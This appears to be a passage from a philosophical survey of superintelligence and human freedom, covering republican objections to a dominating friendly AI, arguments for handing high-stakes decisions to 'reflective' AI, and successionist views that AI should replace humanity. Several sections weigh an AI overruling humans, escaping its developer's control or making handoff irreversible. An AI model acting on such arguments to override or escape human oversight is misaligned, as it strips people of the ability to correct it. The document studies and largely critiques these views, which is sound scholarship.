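Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce our freedom, but questions whether this would be bad. Luck first compares the AI to God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Even a God who never interfered in anyone's choices would have the power to do so, and God's goodness would not remove that power any more than an AI's friendliness would. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God does not exist.

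Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope the opposite. They have to reject at least one of Sparrow's premises, though the comparison doesn't show which. Luck also quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the ideal republican state. Pettit may only have meant that humans are fallible.

Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists would. Sparrow could also reply that nobody decides whether God exists, whereas a small number of people would decide to build a superintelligence and so put a master over everyone else. Someone might be delighted to discover a benevolent God and still object to a company making one. But this second reply is an objection to how the AI comes to power, so it would no longer apply if everyone had agreed to build it.

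Luck then disputes the first premise, that we should want to be free, by describing two futures. In both, humans use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though it is the only one in which the AI dominates humans. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

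Sparrow can agree that the second future is better. A loss of freedom can be outweighed and still be a loss, as when a government confines people to their homes during an epidemic. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have to agree that they should become an AI's pets, but regards that possibility as a threat rather than a promise.

Republicans can also question whether saving the aliens in Luck's story requires a dominator. They have always wanted the law to stop people from dominating others, and the aliens' freedom is at stake too. Saving the aliens requires a power that can stop humanity, but that power could be accountable. A court with human and alien judges could have given the order and left the AI to enforce it. Luck's story has no such court, and without one it would be hard to prefer the future in which the aliens die.

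Luck also challenges the first premise with a more ordinary example, parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it altogether would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. Gheaus recommends the least dominating way of raising children that still provides both. Luck would treat a superintelligence's power similarly, weighing each interference against the freedom it would take away. For example, it is right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a little too harshly.

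Sparrow has a good answer to this. Children can't yet run their own lives, and they eventually grow up. Until then, relatives, teachers and courts can step in against a bad parent. Adults living under a superintelligence would never outgrow its power and would have no one to appeal to. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The example supports that limited claim, but not the further claim that it would be permissible to dominate every adult on Earth.

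Luck's view also leaves the AI to judge when it is right to interfere. People who favour handoff, in which humans deliberately let AI make most high-stakes decisions, may welcome this if the AI has better judgement. But a republican would call it arbitrary power, because the people affected could not overrule the AI. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

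### Coalitions and gentle giants

The third premise, that the mere capacity to interfere arbitrarily amounts to domination, may imply too much. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them could overpower the slave together, but none could do so alone. By republican reasoning, the slave is still unfree, because the slave's only protection is the masters' goodwill.

Simpson then compares the slave to a young Dalit, a member of a group at the bottom of India's caste system, who takes water from a well that upper castes also use. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely given up caste. The villagers could still change their minds and attack the Dalit together, and only their convictions stop them. Any group that could gang up on someone has the same power, including the police who might offer protection, and kings and generals are as exposed to it as anyone else.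 If the capacity to interfere is enough to make people unfree, everybody is already unfree, and a superintelligence would not take away a freedom they had.

The problem is especially awkward for Pettit because he wants citizens to be able to overthrow their government together, and a group that can do that can surely overpower any one of its members.

Lovett and Pettit reply that most groups that might gang up on someone don't yet have the ability to do it. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many people live along her route, and any two of them could attack her if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't coordinate unless each knew the other wanted to and both knew of a time and place to act. In a healthy society, even asking would be risky. So the residents don't dominate her, though they might become able to.

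By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century dominated any Black person who came in, even if nobody said a word. The customers all knew that if one of them ordered the newcomer out, the others would help. Lovett and Pettit add that being ready to resist an abusive government does not make citizens ready to attack a neighbour, and that they would probably turn on anyone who suggested it.

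This is convincing about strangers in a park but less so about three masters who could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit admit the slave might have good reason to fear them. Yet they say the masters don't dominate the slave until they have the means to coordinate, which makes the slave's freedom depend on whether the masters have talked to each other. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that the protection it requires is too vague to say for certain.

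If Lovett and Pettit's answer works, it supports Sparrow's argument. Human crowds seldom dominate anyone because their members find it hard to act together, but a single superintelligence would not have that problem. It would be more like one master than like the people who live beside the park. Many AI systems built by rival companies might be more like those residents, unless they could find one another and agree on a plan much faster than people can.

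An example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, which Simpson mentions in a footnote, is even closer to friendly AI. A gentle giant with overwhelming power lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the people nearby but doesn't make them less free. Simpson observes that we have no gentle giants, so republican freedom is possible for us, other things equal. AI developers may be about to create the equivalent of one.

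Simpson concludes that it must be possible to be free while living among people who could hurt you but are too decent to do it. If so, perhaps an AI's good character could protect our freedom as our neighbours' does. But when one neighbour turns violent, the others can step in, whereas there might be no one strong enough to stop a superintelligence that turned violent.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is about subordination, or inferior standing to someone else, rather than lost freedom. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny holds that powerful people do not subordinate others if they are firmly disposed not to use their power over them. A friendly AI might meet that condition even though it could not meet Pettit's. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit defends the republican account and argues that Kolodny's book misrepresents domination in some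 respects.

### Whether greater ability brings this power

Sparrow's fourth premise, that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices at will, is a prediction taken from writers on superintelligence, who expect such an AI to be able to defeat human attempts to limit its power. In the past, though, domination has seldom depended on superior ability. As Lovett and Pettit point out, slave owners got their power largely from laws and customs, such as the Fugitive Slave Act, which northerners helped enforce. Husbands had more power over their wives because many employers refused to hire women. The slaves and wives could easily have been more capable than the people who dominated them.

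A very capable AI might therefore dominate nobody if it has no access to money, weapons or communications. Even a crude program could help a bank dominate its customers if it decides who gets a loan. It is harder to judge an AI that has no power yet but could easily acquire it. According to Simpson, Pettit requires the capacity to interfere to be "more or less ready to be exercised", and denies that you dominate people just because you might one day develop superhuman powers. By this standard, an AI that would need months to escape from its developer's computers does not yet dominate anyone. It would be strange to say the same of an AI that could escape in a second, and the theory gives little help with the cases in between.

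People become less free when something more capable can interfere with them and they cannot hold it in check, not simply because it exists. Whether people can oversee AI that is more capable than they are is an empirical question. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A republican would ask whether people keep that control only because the AI lets them.

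### Whether the master is the AI or its owner

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone, because they have no will. They think government by algorithm might even reduce domination, since it would leave less to the discretion of officials, whose decisions can be affected by hunger or a bad mood. But as Hamilton (2025) points out in *Digital Domination*, they attach conditions. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may pass on the will of the people who made it.

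Hamilton thinks that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising already dominate people, as do the companies that develop them. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to avoid interference, as the slave of a kindly master might, even though nobody has interfered with him. Users can do little to hold the companies to account, and governments find it difficult because the companies operate across borders and release products faster than regulators can respond. The ring buyer loses very little freedom, but the same companies can also influence elections.

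Who the master is would depend on who could redirect a more capable AI or shut it down. An obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to the company or government that owned it, and making it more obedient would only increase that power. If the AI escaped its owner's control, the owner would be subject to it along with everyone else. Courts, regulators and voters can restrain a company that still needs licences and staff, so a republican could tolerate very capable AI as long as its owners remained answerable to the public. Sparrow's conclusion that we should not want such an AI to exist is easiest to defend when no human institution could restrain either the AI or its owner.

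### Human power over AI

If domination is wrong even when the master is kind, people need to justify the power they have over any AI system with moral standing, meaning one whose interests matter for their own sake. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that whether more control is better depends on who is controlling whom, whereas most writing about control of AI assumes that it is. Self-control seems good in itself, and Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth. If an AI system is an extension of its users' own agency, controlling it may be a kind of self-control. Nyholm's example is a military unit that keeps its AI technology in check. But controlling another adult is usually bad in itself. If some AI systems were persons, people would face what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, because it could be unsafe to give up control of them and wrong to keep it.

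Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, and is more concerned that complete control over a machine that looks and behaves like a person symbolises control of real people. Nyholm therefore advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason. If such robots are built anyway, people could control them in a way that shows they find doing so distasteful.

The symbolic wrong seems minor compared with how people would be treating an AI system that really had moral standing. By Pettit's three conditions, its developer would dominate it almost completely. The developer could delete it or copy it, and could also retrain it to want different things, which even slave owners couldn't do to the people they enslaved. Republicans who object to rule by a kind superintelligence can't defend this arrangement by saying the developer is kind. They could argue that human safety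 outweighs the AI's freedom, and they may be right, but a superintelligence could offer the same kind of justification for ruling humans.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 that nobody wants, or should want, complete control. Even a jealous partner doesn't want to decide how often the other person blinks, and an AI system would lose most of its usefulness if people had to dictate everything it did. Vacek proposes talking about "considerable" control instead, and argues that it is often acceptable to have this over other people, as parents do over their children and the head of a research project does over the team. Each role limits that control. An employer, for example, may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. Similarly, people may make sure that an emotional support robot is safe and therapeutic, but probably shouldn't force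 it to hurt anyone or use slurs.

Vacek's examples show that it isn't always wrong to control another person, but most involve people who have some protection. Employees can resign or go to court, and the law limits what an employer may demand. Without these protections, an employer would dominate the staff even if the orders were reasonable. An AI system can't resign or sue. If it had moral standing, Vacek's comparison would justify considerable control over it only if someone other than its owner enforced limits on that control on its behalf.

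Humans can reduce domination among themselves by living under laws they control together. Sharing such laws with a superintelligence would require each side to be able to hold the other to account, and humans might be too weak to do so. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI's freedom and our own. Anyone who thinks that humans and AI could not share power in this way, and that it is wrong for either to dominate the other, has a reason not to create a superintelligence with moral standing.

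## The view that it does not matter who decides if the decisions are good

Some writers think humans should deliberately give up control once AI can make better decisions than people. They judge a government by what it does for everyone affected, including animals and any AI systems that turn out to be conscious. On this view, republicans who would reject a kind and wise ruler put too much weight on who holds power compared with how the ruler uses it.

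*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the strongest case for this view. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate very fast AI progress. His two main claims are that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that this AI should be "reflective", meaning that it weighs moral arguments and sometimes changes its values because of them, even if its values end up far from those people hold now. A reader could accept either claim without the other.

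### Why AI might decide better

Evolution selected people for having children, and only incidentally for being honest or kind. Developers can design AI with moral aims in mind, so Bentham's Bulldog sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. Bentham's Bulldog considers today's models nicer and more reflective than people, and would probably prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But a model's considerate answers in a chat may not predict how it would act with an army and rivals, since many people stopped being considerate once they had both.

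AI may also be more competent than humans. A very advanced civilisation might have to divide up the resources of space without wasting most of them on rivalry, or stop a small group from using some future technology to threaten everyone else. During very rapid technological change, many such problems could arise within a short time, and some threats could require a response faster than any human can manage.

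The essay is about moral mistakes at least as much as practical ones. Nearly every past society oppressed some group or routinely tortured prisoners, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. We may be wrong about wild animals, for example. They make up almost all sentient beings and suffer in enormous numbers, yet most people have never thought about whether this matters. Future people might be just as careless about digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which could vastly outnumber humans.

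Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans who stayed in charge and had AI advisers would follow the advice when it mattered most. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and they would probably be even less willing to reorganise society for the sake of wild animals. The essay compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

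### What would have to be true first

Because handing over to the wrong AI could be disastrous, Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions:

- People have strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming, either from how it behaves when it could get away with misbehaving or from studying its internal workings.
- It is good at philosophy and wants to find moral truths. Professional philosophers could judge whether it surpasses the best humans.
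- It does not try to lock in its current values.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, unlike those of current models.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it takes on, and immensely superior to humans before it takes on most of them.
- It has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and has then spent a period advising humans on the most important decisions.

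Some of these conditions are hard to check together. An AI that changes its values for a good reason can look much like one whose values have drifted or one that was hiding its real values. If it concluded that morality required something almost everyone opposed, people would have to use their own moral judgement, which the handoff was meant to improve on, to decide whether it had discovered a truth or become misaligned.

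The transfer could be gradual. Governments might give political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber and outvote humans. Rival groups might also agree to let AI decide, each expecting it to prove them right. Forethought's podcast on the essay adds the possibility of electing an AI, a "President Claude".

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already hand over power in ways few object to. Voters leave most decisions to elected representatives. Each generation also leaves the world to the next, and most people would oppose making today's values permanent, even though they would disagree with some of what their descendants will believe. The comparison with representatives supports handing power to AI only while voters can remove it. The comparison with descendants is closer, because the dead never get their power back. But children, unlike AI, grow up among the people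 they will replace, have much the same needs, and don't have to be tested for hidden motives before they inherit.

### Frozen values and drifting values

Many people would dislike a future governed by values they find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, over very long periods, human values will either stay roughly the same or change. Keeping them the same would mean locking them in, which seems appalling if we imagine the ancient Egyptians having done it to us. If values change, the distant future will be alien whether or not humans hand over control. Without deliberate reflection, the values that survive will tend to be those that spread most efficiently, and there is no reason to expect these to be good.

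The dilemma works against anyone who objects only that future values would be strange. But someone might care more about how values change. A woman who gives up her grandparents' religion after years of arguing with them has taken part in the change, which she would not have done if an AI had settled the matter for her. A society can also keep a procedure, such as regular elections, while letting its values change. Bentham's Bulldog expects such arrangements to fail in the long run, because AI will be so much more capable that competition will push people to give it the important decisions. If that is right, people can choose only which kind of AI makes them.

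The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would give even unaligned AI legal rights and some control of the future, without assuming that it will be wiser than people. Barnett argues that privileging human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint, that AI systems may well be conscious, and that they will probably share many of our moral concepts because they learn from human writing. Barnett compares this to people accepting that their children will have some control of the future despite their disagreements. Barnett suggests testing the usual arguments for human control by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they still sound impartial.

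One reply is that AI will probably not care about the same things as people, so the future would be worse by human standards. Barnett answers that this assumes human standards are the right ones, and that humans disagree too much to have a single set of values. Since nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would do more or less good than a human one, Barnett recommends suspending judgement.

This is a good argument for counting AI's interests, if it has any. It is a weaker argument for letting AI decide, because a being's interests can matter fully even if, like most six-year-olds, it would govern terribly. Suspending judgement about how well AI would govern also gives no reason to put it in charge instead of humans, particularly if the change is permanent.

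Others are more confident that reflection leads to good values. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes how Davidad, an AI safety researcher, accepts gradual disempowerment as inevitable and not necessarily bad. He is a moral realist, meaning he thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes. He thinks human values matter because cultural evolution has brought them close enough to those truths for reflection to reach them, not because the values are ours.

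### Whether losing a say is a loss

If AI made most high-stakes decisions, humanity would be largely disenfranchised. Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies, one of which is that handoff would probably reduce disenfranchisement overall. Most future beings are likely to be digital, and humans who stayed in charge might deny them any say and ignore their interests. This reply works only if digital minds are conscious, and only for some kinds of handoff. Giving digital minds the vote would enfranchise them, but putting a few wise AI systems in charge would leave almost all digital minds as voteless as humans.

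Another reply is that humans could keep control of what they care about most, including the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. People might give up very little by their own standards, since few of them have plans for other galaxies, which would take an extremely long time to reach. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans might go on making serious moral mistakes at home, but considers the arrangement worthwhile anyway. But humans would depend on a far more powerful civilisation around them keeping its word. On the republican view of freedom, they would be like slaves of an indulgent master, however large their share of resources.

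The remaining reply is that self-government may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. Children can't vote, and few people think the public must be consulted before researchers choose which cancer treatments to develop. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a view of this kind. In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor explains that Raz thought an authority is justified if people are likely to do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, democracy is valuable only as a means to sound decisions.

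Bentham's Bulldog finds this view plausible but does not rely on it, arguing that even if it matters that humans have a say, it can't matter enough to outweigh the benefits of better decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, so for each human who lost a vote, life might get better for billions of others.

The claim that self-government has no final value differs from the claim that it has some, but something else outweighs it. If the first is true, losing self-government would not harm humans whose welfare was permanently guaranteed, and they would need no compensation. If the second is true, they would lose something valuable, and it would be wrong to take it from them unnecessarily. The solar-system compromise makes much more sense on the second claim. On the first, there would be only practical reasons to leave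 humans in charge of anything, such as getting them to agree. Luck's idea of "optimal" freedom, which accepts a dominating AI in exchange for a better world, also belongs with the second claim.

To support the claim that self-government is outweighed, the essay gives the example of a war that would wipe out a continent, and argues that taking away one person's vote would have been worth it if that had prevented the war. Most people would agree, but the war would kill people who already exist, whereas much of what humans would forgo by staying in charge is happy lives that would never begin. Many people don't think failing to create a life wrongs anyone. The example fits better if humans in charge would cause digital minds to suffer.

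### How likely handoff would have to be to succeed

Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of future. In the best world, someone arranges things according to the correct values. A compromise world follows a bargain between reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, no moral view directs what happens, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a successful handoff would lead to the best world if there are objective moral truths and to a compromise world if there are not, while continued human control would lead to an unguided one.

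The compromise would work like a parliament. Suppose that half of humanity, after careful reflection, would want as much total welfare as possible. These totalists would get half the seats. Another 30% might go to people who see no moral reason to create additional happy people, and 20% to critical-level theorists, who think that a new life improves the world only if it is good enough. These groups would want very different futures. A totalist's ideal future might contain vast numbers of lives that are barely worth living, which a critical-level theorist could consider worse than an empty universe.

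Because so much depends on getting such questions right, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise. Suppose each fraction is exactly a tenth, so that the best world is worth 100 points, the compromise 10 and the unguided world 1, and suppose a failed handoff is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that handoff leads to the best world and *q* the chance that it leads to a compromise, handoff is worth 100*p* + 10*q*. It is better than human control if this is more than 1, which is true if the chance of the best world is above 1% or the chance of a compromise is above 10%.

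Other assumptions give very different thresholds. Let *H* be the value of a human-run future, *S* the value of self-government for its own sake, which humans lose in any handoff, and *F* the value of a failed handoff. If a handoff leads either to the best world, valued at 100, with probability *p*, or to failure, it has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than (*H* + *S* − *F*) / (100 − *F*).

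| Assumption | *H* | *S* | *F* | Chance of the best world must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's ceilings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Humans do fairly well by themselves | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Self-government has final value | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| Both of these, with more weight on self-government | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70% |
| A failed handoff is bad | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10% |
| A failed handoff is terrible | 1 | 0 | −100 | 50.5% |

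If a human-run future is worth 50, even a guaranteed compromise world worth 10 is no longer good enough. If every handoff that missed the best world led to a compromise instead of failure, the chance of the best world would still have to exceed about 44% for a handoff to be worthwhile.

In the follow-up essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at "maybe 60%", far above 1% and even above 50%. But someone would also have to build that AI, align it and give it power without a company or government capturing it. If there were an even chance of all that, the overall chance of success would be 30%. That is ample on the essay's figures, but too low if humans would do fairly well by themselves.

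So the case depends at least as much on pessimism about humans as on optimism about AI. Bentham's Bulldog is pessimistic, believing that people rarely try to work out what would be best and that almost all possible value lies in futures that someone has deliberately optimised. A person who thinks a galaxy full of happy people is not billions of times better than a planet full of them would rate the human-run future much higher.

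Counting a failure as 0 is also generous. The essay warns that a future designed around the wrong theory of population ethics could be actively bad, and an AI would presumably pursue the wrong theory very efficiently. Humans could create terrible futures too, so anyone who lowers *F* should consider whether *H* is also too high.

Self-government changes the result less than one might expect. On the essay's figures, it would have to be worth five times as much as everything good in the whole human-run future to raise the threshold even to 6%. But no value of *S* properly represents the belief, held by many people who value self-government, that it is a right others may not take away merely because they could produce enough happiness somewhere else.

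### "What makes you boss?"

Even if an AI met all six conditions and knew best, the political philosopher David Estlund would deny that this entitled it to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". By authority he means the moral power to place others under an obligation by commanding them. Even a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from the surgeon's expertise.

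Estlund uses religion to show what is wrong with the inference. If one religion is true, its followers know important things that nobody else does, but this does not permit them to force everyone else to live by their doctrines. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This standard excludes objections from people who are crazy or vicious, but still counts objections from many people who are reasonable and mistaken.

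In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argues that rule by the better educated fails this requirement because educated people might share some unnoticed trait that distorts their moral judgement. A reasonable citizen's suspicion of such a trait is enough, even if the trait doesn't exist. The same suspicion would be at least as reasonable about AI systems that a handful of companies had built by similar methods.

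Estlund was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that many voters hold irrational beliefs about economics. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's argument is circular, since a view might count as reasonable merely because it is popular. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that a majority bosses people too, and that some bosses are legitimate, but denies that knowing best makes them legitimate.

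Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could settle every question by tossing a coin, since all citizens would be equal in having no influence on the result. Estlund compares democracy to trial by jury. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because juries do better than chance. He argues that democracy likewise has authority because it does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. There may well be a more accurate procedure that some qualified points of view could not accept.

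A defender of handoff could use another of Estlund's ideas against him. Estlund holds that people can come under an authority without consenting to it, if it would have been wrong to refuse. When the welfare of billions is at stake, it might be wrong to refuse a wise AI's authority. But this argument would work only if no reasonable person could doubt the AI's wisdom, and at present reasonable people doubt even that there are moral truths for it to discover. That could change after a century of excellent advice, when doubting the AI might be as unreasonable as doubting that surgeons understand anatomy.

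In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter is more open to rule by experts than Estlund is. Peter argues that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority, but that political questions are often too complex for anyone to have robust enough expertise. If AI acquired that expertise and could demonstrate it, Peter's reason for caution would be much weaker.

### Being visibly treated as an equal

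Thomas Christiano thinks democracy is valuable in itself, for reasons that don't depend on doubts about expertise. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. They can't tell from society's laws whether it treats them as equals, because they disagree about what equal treatment requires. But everyone can see whether they have an equal say. According to *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say*, an equal say serves people's interests in correcting for cognitive biases, being at home in the world and having equal moral standing.

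AI rule would treat humans equally in one sense, since none of them would have a vote. A good AI might also correct for bias better than elections do. The other interests are harder for it to satisfy. However well the AI governed, people would live in a world arranged according to its judgement, and it would decide whether to take their opinions about justice into account.

Christiano regards the value of democracy as intrinsic but conditional, much as pleasure might be good in itself except when a sadist enjoys someone's pain. A vote to strip some citizens of their basic rights has no authority, and a court may be right to strike it down. Even then something is lost, because it would have been better for the assembly to make a just decision itself. Similarly, an AI that overruled humans to prevent an atrocity could be doing the right thing, even though it would have been better if the humans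 had behaved decently without it.

Christiano's argument could also count against keeping humans in charge. He thinks an equal say is especially appropriate where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. If digital minds had interests of their own and shared a society with us, denying them a vote would publicly treat them as inferiors. Including them might leave humans permanently outvoted, but each human would have as much say as anyone else. But a human on Earth may have almost no stake in a settlement ten thousand light years away, so the solar-system compromise fits the argument better than it first appears.

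According to Forethought (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would rather give the vote to AI systems that have their own values than defer entirely to a superintelligence. This would answer Christiano's objection more directly than appointing an AI ruler. But a company could create a majority within days by copying its AI systems, a problem that human elections don't have.

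### Judging a better moral philosopher

It is hard to know when overruling an AI on a moral question would be a mistake. Carlsen's wins show that he plays better chess than a beginner, but moral philosophy has no equivalent of winning. One question raised on Forethought's podcast is whether humans could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

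Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans might be able to tell which AI systems are good at philosophy, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers could pick out systems somewhat better than themselves, those systems could evaluate the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". The evaluators would grade the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog admits that equally skilled philosophers might still disagree. The ideal follower of Kant may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder would not lead to a single answer.

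Fin Moorhouse, the podcast's host, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. A small error rate could matter a great deal. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging the next correctly, and later generations never repaired mistakes, the chance of ten generations without a mistake would be about 60%.

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose which AI systems to trust on philosophical questions. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust those systems on questions whose answers cannot be checked. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that a way of reasoning that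 works in physics might fail in ethics, where a good reasoner with the wrong starting intuitions could remain wrong for ever.

If several systems independently reached the same moral conclusion, that would be some evidence for it, though much weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing. Human graders could also distort the result. The podcast discusses the worry that developers might select against conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. This is a particular problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who expects the right moral view to look bizarre to us. Graders might reject the truth because it seemed bizarre, but if they tolerated bizarre answers, they would have trouble noticing an AI that had gone badly wrong.

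Another Forethought episode, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, the arguments from virtue and speed conflict, because the pressure to let AI make fast decisions would come before AI was wise enough to make them.

Bentham's Bulldog also offers a more modest fallback argument. Current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and it would be surprising if future models could not at least surpass the best humans. Such an AI would probably miss most of the value the future could have, but it might still govern more sensibly than people do. That may well be true, but it is at least as good a reason to give the AI a larger advisory role as it is to give up the power to overrule it.

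### A decision that may be final

If people misjudged the AI, they might never be able to take control back. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control can lead to permanent mistakes too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog also sees no obvious reason why it is safer to start with humans in power than with AI in power, if power may later pass to the other. One reason, though, is that humans in charge can hand power to a more capable AI whenever they like, while an AI in charge would have to agree to hand it back, or at least not prevent humans from taking it.

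The essay recommends making an early handoff reversible if possible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. The Forethought podcast also discusses the alternative, which is to "tie ourselves to the mast" by making the handoff irreversible. A right to take back control would be a safeguard against a bad AI, but it would also let people dismiss a good one as soon as it asked them to do something unwelcome. The essay makes the same objection to a human veto. The right would also be of little use to leaders who based every decision on the AI's own briefings, a situation that a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs* likens to a handoff in disguise.

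Bentham's Bulldog mainly discusses whether to hand over, and says less about when. The 1% threshold compares handing over now with never handing over, but humans could also wait. Suppose that a handoff today had a 20% chance of producing the best world, and that fifty more years of work on alignment and moral philosophy would raise this to 60%. On the essay's figures, handing over now is worth 20 points, never handing over is worth 1, and a handoff in fifty years would be worth 60. Bentham's Bulldog worries that short-term measures against handoff would make it less likely ever to happen, but in this example waiting is still the best choice unless it carries more than about a 68% chance that the handoff never happens.

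## The view that more capable AI should succeed humanity

Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. This goes further than the handoff defended in Forethought's essay, which would transfer decisions to AI and, in one version, leave humans the solar system. Someone could let AI run every ministry and court and still want humans to exist under its care. Some successionists mean mainly that AI should steer the future. Others mean that AI should also replace humans as the beings whose experiences make the future worth having, so a universe without humans could be better than one full of them.

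### From "mind children" to a "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view a lasting image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that of intelligent machines as humanity's children. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), quotes Moravec as less alarmed than many people about future machines because they would be our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". If machines are our progeny, being succeeded by them is no more a defeat than being outlived by one's children.

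At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, an unfair preference for one's own species.

The best-known scientist to hold the view is probably Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

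1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this. The universe made stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed things. People can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers who understand it can deliberately change it. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development.

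The claim that power goes to the most intelligent is also a step in the second-species argument, and the same doubts apply. The lack of a world government makes it hard to hold back superintelligence, but rival states have sometimes agreed to give up a technology, as they did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even if succession is inevitable, it might be terrible. Sutton is open to change partly because the current state of the world seems "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian under the last tsar also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks.

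Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they decide. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote a remark by Sutton that is even harder to reconcile with voluntary change. He asked the audience to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone, and then to consider whether it is so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life.

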